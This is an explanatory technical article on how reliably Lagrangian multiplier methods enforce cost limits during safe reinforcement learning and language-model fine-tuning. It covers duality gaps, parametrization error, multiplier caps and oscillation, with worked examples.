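# How reliable are Lagrangian constraints for enforcing safety during model training?

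## What is a Lagrangian safety constraint, and what would make it reliable?

A Lagrangian safety constraint trains an AI system to do a task well while keeping its measured harm under a limit. The training algorithm penalises harm, increasing the penalty's weight while harm exceeds the limit and decreasing it when harm falls below. This weight is called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ (lambda). Mathematicians have used Lagrange multipliers since the eighteenth century to solve optimisation problems with constraints. Engineers use the method in safe reinforcement learning, where a robot or program learns by trial and error under safety requirements, and in fine-tuning language models, as in the well-known Safe RLHF method.

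A developer training an assistant to answer users' questions might score every reply twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm, and require that harm average at most 2 points per conversation. The helpfulness score is the *reward*, the harm score is the *cost*, and 2 is the *limit*. The *policy* is the model, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible reply in each situation. A policy is *feasible* if it stays within the limit.

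Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping the two scores separate rather than combining them into one number. They write that safety requirements usually have a saturation point. Once harm is low enough, reducing it further makes the system no safer in any useful sense, and a limit expresses that directly. They also conjecture that a cost function transfers between tasks better than a reward function does, since "do not strike a human" applies whatever a robot is building.

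### The constrained problem

The standard mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r, one or more cost functions c with a limit d for each, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. For the assistant, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. A policy π has an expected total reward and an expected total cost:

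R(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and E is the average over the conversations that the policy produces. The problem is then:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Conventions for measuring cost vary slightly. Ray and colleagues drop the discount and add up costs over an episode of fixed length, counting 1 for every step with an unsafe contact, so a limit of 25 allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. In every version, the limit applies to the average, so a policy can meet it even if a few conversations have costs far above it.

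### From a limit to a price

The Lagrangian combines the two totals into a single quantity:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The constrained problem is the same as finding the policy that maximises the minimum of L over all λ ≥ 0. If a policy averages 6 harm points against the limit of 2, the bracket equals 4, so L falls towards minus infinity as λ grows. If a policy averages 1.5 points, the bracket is negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the plain reward. Maximising over policies therefore picks the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the limit.

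Training algorithms usually work in the opposite order, looking for the best policy for a given λ and then adjusting λ. This order is practical because ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms can do the first step. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, 2019) points out that when λ is fixed, the Lagrangian is the expected total of a modified reward, which any such algorithm can maximise. Swapping the order can change the optimal value, and the difference is called the duality gap.

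The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation". Strictly, λ penalizes every unit of cost, including those within the limit d. The remaining term, λd, does not depend on the policy. The limit therefore affects the policy only through λ, and a wrong λ optimizes the policy for a different limit.

Bista gives the example of a drone that relays network traffic and can make one of three moves, with λ set to 4. Flying to a crowded spot at high power brings 5.2 more reward and 1.4 more cost than the drone's usual behaviour in that state, for a net score of 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4. Hovering brings 2.8 more reward and 0.2 more cost, for a net score of 2.0. Flying to the charger brings 0.7 more reward and 0.5 less cost, for a net score of 2.7. Raising λ from 0 to 4 therefore reverses the ranking, moving the charger from last to first and the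 crowded spot from first to last.

Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved for systems with finitely many states that the cost of the best policy never rises as λ rises. They also proved that some finite λ is enough to meet the limit, provided at least one policy has a cost strictly below it. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how large λ should be by plotting the best achievable reward against the cost allowed. The value of λ should match the slope of that curve at the limit, which is the extra reward gained by allowing one more unit of cost. In eight benchmark tasks for simulated robots, they found that this slope varied between tasks and between limits within the same task, so a good λ for one limit may be a poor one for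 another.

### One round of training

A primal-dual method finds the policy and the price together. "Primal" refers to the policy and "dual" to λ. Each round has four steps.

1. The current policy runs for a batch of episodes, or answers a batch of prompts.
2. The algorithm averages the cost per episode. It usually also trains two networks, called critics, to predict the reward and the cost that follow from each state. How far an action beats or misses the prediction is its *advantage*, and there is one advantage for reward and one for cost.
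3. The algorithm shifts the policy towards actions with a high value of reward advantage minus λ times cost advantage. The standard baseline, PPO-Lagrangian, does this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restrains how far the policy moves in one update.
4. The algorithm updates the price: λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit)), where η is a step size.

The maximum with zero in step 4 stops the price from going negative, which would amount to paying the model for harm.

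In an invented example, an assistant averaging x harm points can reach a helpfulness of at most 12x − x². Bolder answers help more, with diminishing returns, up to a peak at x = 6. The limit on average harm is 2 points. For a given λ, the policy that maximises 12x − x² − λx has x = 6 − λ/2. λ starts at 0, η is 1, and we assume that step 3 always finds the best policy for the current λ.

| Round | λ | Average harm | Helpfulness | Harm minus limit | Next λ |
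|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 27 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 2.5 | 23.75 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The gap between λ and its correct value, 8, halves each round. Harm approaches 2 and helpfulness approaches 20, the most that any policy within the limit can achieve here. Eight is also the slope of the curve 12x − x² at x = 2. Every policy along the way breaks the limit, because λ rises only when harm exceeds it.

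A larger step size makes λ and harm oscillate as they converge. With η = 3, λ takes the values 0, 12, 6, 9 and 7.5, while harm takes the values 6, 0, 3, 1.5 and 2.25. The same pattern appears in real training. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes violations during training to oscillation and overshoot, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the cause as multiplier updates that lag behind the policy.

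Working code differs from the toy example in small ways. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, lists a default cost limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001 and a step size of 0.035. If the first batch averages a cost of 50, the plain formula would move λ from 0.001 to 0.876. SafePO instead passes the excess to Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. Adam's first step is about 0.035 however large the excess, so λ rises only to about 0.036, and a policy at twice the permitted cost initially receives almost no penalty. The library also divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ. At λ = 8, the reward therefore has a weight of one ninth and the cost eight ninths, which keeps the policy updates from growing with λ.

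The parts of this loop predate deep learning. Beutler and Ross attached a multiplier to a limit on average cost, with communication networks and computer operating systems in mind. Eitan Altman developed the general theory of CMDPs in work including *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (1998) and a 1999 textbook. The learning algorithm goes back to *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes* (Borkar, 2005). *Finite-Time Analysis of Three-Timescale Constrained Actor-Critic...* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2023) credits Borkar with the first method of this type for CMDPs and with a proof that it converges.

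Borkar's proof requires the critic to learn fastest, the policy more slowly, and λ slowest. The proof for *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), a later algorithm for deep networks, relies on the same separation. It treats the policy and λ as fixed when analyzing the critic, and treats the critic as converged and λ as fixed when analyzing the policy. The worked example assumes this separation by letting the policy settle completely before λ changes. In a training run on a large network, the policy gets only a few gradient steps per round, so the condition holds only roughly. Borkar's proof also assumes that policies and values are stored in lookup tables rather than represented by a neural network.

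### Why not fix the price by hand?

Many developers instead choose λ once and keep it fixed, which requires nothing extra to implement. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) note in *Position* that a fixed penalty is the loop above with η = 0.

Nobody knows the right penalty beforehand. In the worked example, a penalty of 6 leaves harm at 3, above the limit. A penalty of 10 reduces harm to 1, but it also reduces helpfulness to 11, when 20 was achievable within the limit. The right penalty also depends on units. If the developer multiplies the helpfulness scale by ten, the right penalty becomes 80, and the old penalty of 8 now gives a harm score of 5.6. Rescaling helpfulness doesn't change the meaning of the harm limit of 2. The adaptive loop would still move toward 80, although at η = 1 it would close only 5 percent of the remaining distance per round.

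Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs to find a fixed penalty that made a neural network at least 50 percent sparse (half its parameters zero). In another test, they trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 percent. They tried the same 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as a fixed penalty and then as the step size η in the adaptive method. None of the 20 penalties came within a percentage point of the target. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes did, and the other five failed because λ grew too slowly to enforce the constraint before training ended. At the target, the adaptive method reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the closest penalty. They concede that a finer search might well have found a penalty that works.

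That example is one small classifier with one constraint, and people who maintain reinforcement-learning software are less optimistic about tuning. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the guide to another code library, a large starting λ or step size can leave the agent with a low reward, and a small one can lead to violations. The appendix to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks, also describes Lagrangian methods as sensitive to their settings. With a badly chosen η, the adaptive method still solves the stated problem, though slowly or unsteadily, whereas a badly chosen fixed penalty changes which problem is solved.

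Ramirez and colleagues also argue for constraints on grounds of accountability, which they consider the more fundamental reason. Anyone can check whether a model meets a stated limit, and a developer who relaxes the limit has to change a visible number. Lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement just as much but can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues still consider a penalty the more natural choice where no clear threshold exists or where the quantity is only a preference.

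Ray and colleagues also objected that a fixed penalty ignores safety during training, even if it eventually produces a safe policy. They argue that a constrained formulation solves this problem, provided the algorithm satisfies the constraint while it explores. The basic Lagrangian loop does not guarantee this, as the four rounds in the table show. Spoor and colleagues state that automatic updates of λ do not guarantee that the policy will meet the cost limit.

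Unlike a fixed penalty, λ can also help show when a limit is unachievable. Ramirez and colleagues observe that if λ keeps rising without levelling off, the limit is often one the model cannot meet.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

Whether a Lagrangian constraint is reliable depends on which policies must stay within the limit, and in which situations. Three standards are in use, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

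**The limit holds throughout training.** By this standard, every policy produced during training must satisfy C(π) ≤ d. This matters most when a system learns in the real world, because a delivery robot can injure someone in its first hour of training. Early violations may be tolerable for an assistant that trains on stored prompts, because its harmful drafts reach no user. Bista warns that a policy may break the constraint while λ is still adapting, and recommends separate safeguards for physical systems.

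Ray and colleagues propose measuring safety over a whole training run by the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred divided by the number of steps. Multiplying it by the average episode length gives the average cost per episode, which can be compared with the limit. This is a weaker test than requiring every policy during training to stay within the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run with large swings in cost can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

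**The limit holds for the finished model, in situations like those it trained on.** Under this standard, only the policy the developer keeps has to stay within the limit, and an average over training can misrepresent that policy. In the run with η = 3, harm in rounds two and three was 0 and 3. The average of 1.5 is within the limit, but a developer who stopped after round three would keep the model that scores 3. Published figures sometimes average over several policies too. Spoor and colleagues, for instance, report the average cost over the last 5 percent of training, which may differ from the cost of the final policy.

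**The limit holds in deployment.** The formula is still C(π) ≤ d, but the average is now taken over the situations the model encounters in use. Users of the assistant will ask things that the training prompts did not cover, and some will try to provoke harmful answers. In the ordinary setup, λ stops updating when training ends, so it has no influence at this stage. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a model may look compliant during development and still violate the requirement once deployed, and they add that fixed penalties have the same problem.

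Benchmark scores are mostly relevant to the first two standards. In Safety Gym, the test suite that Ray and colleagues built, the positions of obstacles and goals change at random at the start of every episode, so a policy cannot succeed by memorising one layout. But Ray and colleagues do not set aside separate layouts for testing. A policy that meets the limit in Safety Gym has met it in new layouts from the same distribution it trained on. This is some evidence of generalisation, but it does not show how the policy would behave in a different kind of environment.

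## When does solving the dual problem solve the constrained one?

Primal-dual training searches for a multiplier λ that weights the constraint against the objective. It relies on the best policy at that λ also being the best policy within the limit. Whether this is true depends mainly on which policies the training can choose from and how much room the limit leaves them.

### An upper bound at every price

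For each λ, the *dual function* g gives the highest Lagrangian that any policy can reach:

g(λ) = max over π of [ R(π) − λ (C(π) − d) ]

The dual problem is to find the λ ≥ 0 that minimizes g(λ), and that minimum is the *dual value*. The *constrained optimum* is the highest reward that any feasible policy achieves.

g(λ) can never be lower than the constrained optimum. A feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d, so the term −λ(C(π) − d) is zero or positive, and the policy's Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. The maximum over all policies is at least as large again. Mathematicians call this *weak duality*, and it needs no assumptions about the policies, the reward or the cost. *Strong duality* means that the dual value equals the constrained optimum, so that the duality gap is zero.

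In the earlier assistant example, g(λ) = (12 − λ)²/4 + 2λ. At the four values of λ in the table (0, 4, 6 and 7), it equals 36, 24, 21 and 20.25. Each is an upper bound on the highest helpfulness achievable under the constraint, which is 20, and the bound is exact at λ = 8.

The dual function g is also convex for any set of policies. For each policy, the Lagrangian is a straight line in λ with slope d − C(π), the limit minus the policy's cost. At each λ, g is the highest of these lines, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. A search over λ therefore cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. Where a single policy is best, the slope of g is the slope of that policy's line, so the usual update of λ is a gradient descent step on g. The search has one unknown per constraint, even if the policy has billions of weights, but evaluating g is hard because each evaluation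 requires solving a full reinforcement-learning problem.

### A gap worked by hand

Suppose only three policies are available during training. Policy A has reward 10 and cost 10, policy B has reward 3 and cost 4, and policy C does nothing, with reward 0 and cost 0. The cost limit is 5. Each policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state.

| λ | A: 10 − 5λ | B: 3 + λ | C: 5λ | g(λ) |
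|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

B is the best feasible choice, so the constrained optimum is 3. The dual value is 5, at λ = 1, which leaves a gap of 2. B never scores highest at any λ, because A scores higher than B whenever λ is below 7/6 and C scores higher than B whenever λ is above 3/4. A training loop that started at λ = 0 would choose A, raise λ past 1, switch to C, lower λ and return to A. It would keep alternating between A, which reaches twice the constraint limit, and C, which does no useful work, and would never find B, the policy the designer wanted.

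Randomisation closes the gap by raising the constrained optimum from 3 to 5. A mixture policy that flips a coin before each episode, following A on heads and C on tails, has an expected reward of 5 and an expected cost of 5, so it meets the limit and has a higher expected reward than B. The dual value stays at 5 because an average of A and C can never score above the better of the two. Half of the mixture's episodes still have a cost of 10, which a limit on average cost allows.

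A plot of the best feasible reward against the limit shows the same thing. With only the three policies, the plot is a staircase with height 0 for limits below 4, 3 for limits from 4 up to 10, and 10 from there on. The dual value at any limit above zero is the height of the lowest concave curve that stays on or above the staircase. Here that curve is a straight line from (0, 0) to (10, 10) and then flat. At a limit of 5, the dual value is therefore 5, while the best feasible reward is 3. If mixtures of the policies are allowed, the best feasible reward follows the curve, and there is no gap at any limit.

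### Why constrained reinforcement learning has no gap

This plot is called the *perturbation function*, and the main theorem in this area is proved by showing that it is concave. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero even though the problem is not convex in the policy.

A small example shows why the problem is not convex. A robot earns a reward of 1 if it enters a tunnel and then drives on. Policy 1 does both. Policy 2 stays outside, and would turn back if it were put inside. Averaging their action probabilities in each state gives a policy that enters half the time and, once inside, drives on half the time. Its expected reward is one quarter, which is less than the two policies' average of one half.

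The proof avoids this problem by describing each policy by where it spends its time. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Expected total reward is the sum of ρ(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ. Borkar showed in 1988 that the set of achievable occupancy measures is convex, so for each weighted average of two of them, some ordinary policy achieves it. In the tunnel example, the policy that achieves the equal average always drives on once inside, because only policy 1 ever gets there. It enters with probability one half, so it succeeds half the time.

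The rest of the proof compares the best policies at two different cost limits. Some policy has the average of their two occupancy measures, and therefore the average of their rewards and the average of their costs. Its cost is within the average of the two limits, so the best reward at that average limit is at least the average of the two best rewards. The perturbation function is therefore concave, and strong duality follows from a standard result in convex analysis if Slater's condition holds.

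The theorem has three assumptions:

- The maximisation runs over all stochastic policies, so in every state the policy may give the actions any probabilities.
- Rewards and costs are bounded.
- Slater's condition holds, meaning that some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

It covers limits on expected totals and does not extend to a rule that every single episode must obey.

Under these assumptions, Paternain and colleagues conclude that choosing limits and choosing penalty weights can reach the same trade-offs between reward and cost. But converting one to the other is not simple. In a later experiment, they trained a simulated agent to reach a goal while avoiding each of five obstacles with probability 0.999. The final multipliers ranged from 1.128 for the easiest obstacle to 2.835 for the hardest. A fixed weight of 1.128 for all five obstacles left the agent unsafe, while a fixed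 weight of 2.835 kept it safe but lowered the reward.

A zero duality gap also doesn't mean that the right λ identifies the right policy. In the three-policy example, A, C and every mixture of them have the same Lagrangian value at λ = 1. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) rules out nonconvexity as the cause of this difficulty.

### Problems outside the theorem

*Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that the gap is zero for deterministic policies in continuous state spaces under a non-atomicity assumption, which roughly means that no single state has positive probability. Variation in the state can then replace the coin. For example, a robot whose starting position varies continuously can act like A from half of the positions and like C from the rest.

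A duality gap can return when the limit must hold under several possible versions of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The agent earns reward in the first state but must also spend a minimum amount of time in the second. One action moves it from the first state to the second with a probability known only to lie within a range. The worst case for the reward is the high end of that range, and the worst case for the constraint is the low end. Because these worst cases come from different environments, no single occupancy measure describes both the worst-case reward and the worst-case constraint value, so the averaging argument fails.

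The gap in this example can be small. The paper's formulas give a best reward of 1.70 and a dual value of about 1.73 when the unknown probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75, the discount factor is 0.5, and the requirement is half of what the agent can guarantee. Ma and colleagues also note that a primal-dual method may still converge to the best policy when the gap is positive. However, the usual argument for expecting this convergence no longer applies.

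*A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) reports that problems with several agents can also have a duality gap, even when no network restricts the policies. Agents that randomise separately have no shared source of randomness, so they cannot produce some mixtures of joint policies.

### What changes with a neural network

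A neural network can represent only some policies, and training adjusts its weights rather than its occupancy measure. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. The theorem's first assumption therefore fails, and *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) states that strong duality does not hold in general for such policies.

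Paternain and colleagues show that the damage is small if the network is flexible enough. They call a family of networks *ε-universal* if, for every policy, some setting of the weights comes within ε of it in every state. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. Errors can build up, since a slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, where the approximation adds another error. Discounting limits this buildup, so the occupancy measures of the policy and its approximation differ by at most ε/(1 − γ).

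The dual value computed over networks then falls short of the optimum over all policies by at most

(largest reward + λ × largest cost) × ε/(1 − γ)

Here λ is the optimal multiplier for a version of the problem with slightly tighter limits. The formula applies to discounted totals multiplied by 1 − γ, which turns them into averages per step. Without this scaling, the same argument gives ε/(1 − γ)².

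The bound is useful only when ε is tiny. Suppose rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and λ is 9. With ε = 0.001, the permitted shortfall is 10 × 0.001/0.01 = 1, which is the entire range of the average reward. Reducing the permitted shortfall to 0.01 requires ε = 0.00001 in every state, including states the policy rarely visits.

Some common network designs cannot achieve a small ε, however large the network. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in the literature output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A robot controller of this kind can centre its steering on one angle, but it cannot put half of its probability on a sharp left and half on a sharp right, the kind of split that closed the gap in the three-policy example. A language model's output format does not have this restriction, because it gives a probability for every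 possible next token.

Their own experiment used a grid where an agent could reach its goal by a short unsafe bridge or a longer safe one, and had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. When an exact planner found the best route for each λ, the gap vanished. When a single learning step replaced the planner in each round, the gap shrank more slowly. The gap grew when they made the policy coarser by forcing groups of neighbouring squares to share the same action probabilities, and with the coarsest policies the agent could not learn the task.

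The convergence proof also assumes that, for every λ, the learning algorithm gets within some δ of the highest possible Lagrangian. Paternain and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that these algorithms perform well in practice. If training stops at a poor local maximum, the Lagrangian it reaches is lower than g(λ) and may even be lower than the constrained optimum, so the developer can no longer treat it as an upper bound on that optimum. λ is also then updated according to how well the wrong policy meets the constraint.

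The theory for language models has the same division. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) establishes strong duality when the model may choose any distribution over responses and some distribution exceeds every requirement. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) leaves extending its guarantees to policies with trainable parameters for future work, because the problem can then be nonconvex. *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does cover such policies, and proves that a dual method can find the best constrained policy, but only "up to an LLM parametrization gap".

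### Finite data and feasible solutions

The results so far treat average costs as known, but a developer has to estimate them from samples. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, analyse this for supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of examples. The model minimises one average loss while keeping others under their limits. Under their conditions, the difference between the true constrained optimum and the dual value computed from the sample is, with high probability, at most

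(1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ)

Mν is the approximation term. ν measures how closely a single model can match an average of several models, and M measures how sharply the losses change with the model's output. ζ is the estimation term, the largest likely difference between an average over the sample and the true average. It typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Δ is a bound on the multipliers. Strict limits raise this bound, which magnifies both errors.

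A larger network usually has a smaller ν but a larger ζ, because it has more ways to fit the sample by accident. More data reduces ζ, but data about a rare harm or a small group of people may be scarce even in a large dataset. Chamon and colleagues suggest that scarce data can justify both a simpler model and looser limits.

The same theorem guarantees that some model minimising the Lagrangian at the optimal λ exceeds each limit by no more than ζ, but it does not guarantee that every minimiser does so or that training will find one that does. The three-policy example shows the same problem. At λ = 1, policy C is feasible and policy A reaches twice the limit, but minimising the Lagrangian gives no basis for choosing C over A.

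*Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) gives conditions under which every minimiser is nearly feasible. Chiefly, the losses must be convex and smooth in the model's outputs, and the main loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere. This curvature prevents ties. In the assistant example, helpfulness follows a curve, so only one level of harm is optimal at λ = 8. In the three-policy example, reward rises in a straight line from C to A, so every point on the line ties.

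Elenter and colleagues also assume a stricter form of Slater's condition and constraints that do not duplicate one another near the solution. Their bound on the violation scales with the square root of ν, so reducing ν a hundredfold cuts the bound about tenfold. The result is valuable because it applies to whichever minimiser the algorithm finds.

Ordinary constrained reinforcement learning does not satisfy the curvature condition, because expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) adds curvature by rewarding randomness in the policy and penalising large multipliers. Fine-tuning methods for language models often include a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which has a similar effect on the policy.

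Elenter and colleagues trained a small network on the COMPAS dataset to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The constraints required its predictions to stay almost the same when a defendant's recorded gender or race was changed. After accuracy settled, most constraints were each violated in 30 to 45 percent of training steps, and at least one was violated in 85 percent of the steps shown. Increasing the model's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten. This reduction supports the predicted benefit of richer models, but the frequent violations show that a developer could not have stopped training at an arbitrary step and expected to meet every constraint.

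### What a developer can measure

Developers of a large model cannot compute most of the quantities in these bounds. Computing ε or ν would require comparing the network with every policy or average of models that it is supposed to approximate. Computing δ would require finding the best possible value of the Lagrangian, and a developer who could find that would not need an approximate solution. The multiplier in Paternain and colleagues' bound comes from an idealised problem that no training run solves. Chamon and colleagues describe M, ν and ζ as "often hard to estimate" and say that in practice developers set the algorithm's step size and number of rounds by trial and error.

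Existing formulas for ζ are too loose for large networks. One uses the VC dimension, which is roughly the largest number of examples that a class of models can label in every possible way. With 100,000 training examples and a VC dimension of one million, it gives a ζ about 11 times the largest possible loss, so the bound doesn't rule out any possible loss.

A developer can still measure the average cost of a finished model on fresh data without knowing any of the constants above. If cost per conversation has a standard deviation of 3, a test on 10,000 new conversations estimates the average with a standard error of 0.03. A result of 1.9 against a limit of 2 would be good evidence that the model meets the limit on conversations of that kind. No comparable test measures how much helpfulness was lost unnecessarily, because that depends on the unknown constrained optimum. Since testing can check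 whether a particular model meets the limit, the theory is most useful for explaining why flexible models and generous limits help.

### How much room the limit leaves

Slater's condition also controls how large λ may need to be. Suppose some policy has a cost of d − ξ, where ξ is its slack. At the optimal λ, the dual function is at least as large as this policy's Lagrangian, which is its reward plus λξ. It is also no larger than g(0), the highest reward available with no limit at all. Rearranging gives

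optimal λ ≤ (highest reward − reward of the policy with slack) / ξ

In the three-policy example, policy C has reward 0 and slack 5, so the bound on λ is 10/5 = 2, and the true value is 1. If rewards span a range of 10 and the best slack is 0.1, λ may have to reach 100. With several limits, Chamon and colleagues show that the same kind of bound applies to the sum of the multipliers, where ξ is the slack that a single policy achieves on all the limits at once.

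That requirement is easy to meet for a single limit on harm, since an assistant that refuses every request would probably have a low harm score. Adding a limit on unnecessary refusals rules this policy out. Meeting both limits with slack then requires a model that is both cautious and willing to answer, and we may not know before training whether one exists.

A limit of zero sounds natural, but if cost cannot be negative, Slater's condition fails because no policy can have a cost below the limit. Suppose reward is √x when cost is x. The best policy at multiplier λ has a cost of 1/(4λ²), which approaches zero as λ grows but never reaches it, so no finite multiplier enforces the limit. In other cases, a finite multiplier can still enforce the limit even though Slater's condition fails. In the assistant example, λ = 12 would enforce a limit of zero because the first unit of harm adds at most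 12 points of helpfulness.

Algorithms often keep λ between zero and a cap so that the updates don't become too large. The theory that Müller and colleagues use requires the cap to be at least the total reward available in an episode divided by the slack. They can assume a suitable cap in their proofs, but a developer who does not know the slack has to guess one.

If the cap on λ is too low, the adaptive method becomes a fixed penalty once λ reaches the cap. In the assistant example, a cap of 6 would leave harm above the limit, just as the fixed penalty of 6 did. In the three-policy example, a cap of 0.9 makes training choose policy A indefinitely, at twice the permitted cost. λ can no longer rise in response to the violation, and the software may give no warning. Logging λ alongside the cost exposes the problem, because λ staying exactly at its cap while the cost exceeds the limit is a clear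 sign of it.

The final value of λ from an earlier run is a poor guide to where to cap it. Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier with a constraint on its loss on images slightly altered by an attacker. λ rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. A cap of 10 is far above those final values, but it would have held λ to less than a twentieth of its peak while the network was learning to meet the constraint.

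If no policy can meet the limit, λ keeps rising, which is the warning sign Ramirez and colleagues pointed out. Suppose the limit is 2 and the lowest achievable average cost is 2.5. Every policy exceeds the limit by at least 0.5, so with a step size of 1, λ rises by at least 0.5 per round and passes 500 within about a thousand rounds. As λ rises, the dual function falls without bound and reward has less and less influence on training. The policy drifts towards the lowest cost it can reach, which is still above the limit.

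A multiplier can also rise when the limit is achievable, because the network may be too small to represent a feasible policy or the learning algorithm may be failing to find one. The slack bound helps distinguish these cases. If the developer already has a network of the same kind that meets the limit with a slack of 0.5, and rewards span a range of 10, the optimal λ is at most 20. A multiplier that stays at 60 then suggests a problem with the training rather than the limit.

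## Why do the multiplier and the cost oscillate, and what damps them?

Even when the duality gap is zero and the limit is achievable, λ and the cost can oscillate around their correct values without converging. This happens because λ changes only in response to violations that have already happened, and the policy keeps changing in the meantime. The cycle appears even in a toy problem where the policy and λ are each a single number.

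### The smallest oscillation

Let the policy be a single number θ, with a reward of θ, a cost of θ and a limit of 1. The best feasible policy is then θ = 1. The Lagrangian is θ − λ(θ − 1), which rises with θ at the rate 1 − λ, so the correct price is λ = 1. If the policy climbs the Lagrangian while λ follows its usual update, both continuously, then

dθ/dt = 1 − λ  and  dλ/dt = θ − 1

Suppose training starts with the cost at the limit and no penalty, so θ = 1 and λ = 0. The solution is

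θ = 1 + sin t  and  λ = 1 − cos t

| Time t | Cost θ | λ | What the cost does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Rises, because nothing penalises it |
| π/2 | 2 | 1 | Turns and starts to fall |
| π | 1 | 2 | Keeps falling, because λ is twice its correct value |
| 3π/2 | 0 | 1 | Turns and starts to rise |
| 2π | 1 | 0 | Repeats the cycle |

The cost averages exactly 1 over a cycle, so the run meets the limit on average. But the cost exceeds the limit half the time and peaks at twice the limit, and the swings never shrink. The policy reaches the correct value twice per cycle, but λ is 0 or 2 at those moments, which pushes the policy away.

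Real training moves in discrete steps, which makes the oscillations grow slowly. Let u = θ − 1 and v = λ − 1 be the distances from the correct values. If both quantities take a step of size η at the same time, u becomes u − ηv and v becomes v + ηu. This multiplies u² + v² by 1 + η², so the distance from the solution grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step. With η = 0.1, that is 0.5 percent per step, or 64 percent over 100 steps. The rule that λ cannot go below zero eventually stops this growth. λ stays at zero until the cost passes the limit again, and each cycle restarts close to the original one.

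The order of the updates also affects the oscillation. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) recommends updating λ first, then using the new λ to update the policy. It cites an earlier proof that these alternating steps stay bounded on problems like this one, where simultaneous steps diverge. Alternating adds no computation, because the λ update needs only the violation already measured. However, it limits the oscillation without ending it, so the cost keeps crossing the limit.

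### A price that arrives late

The multiplier λ and the cost oscillate because λ is a running total of past violations. In the table, the cost peaks when λ has just reached its correct value. λ keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only once the cost has come back down to the limit. This keeps λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost. Stooke and colleagues saw the same lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons.

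*Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) describes the same lag outside robotics, in a method that adjusts text by gradient descent until it meets several constraints. When the text first satisfies a constraint, the multiplier is still large and takes several steps to fall, so the text moves further inside the limit than necessary. Once the multiplier reaches zero, the constraint no longer affects the updates, and the text drifts back until it breaks the constraint again.

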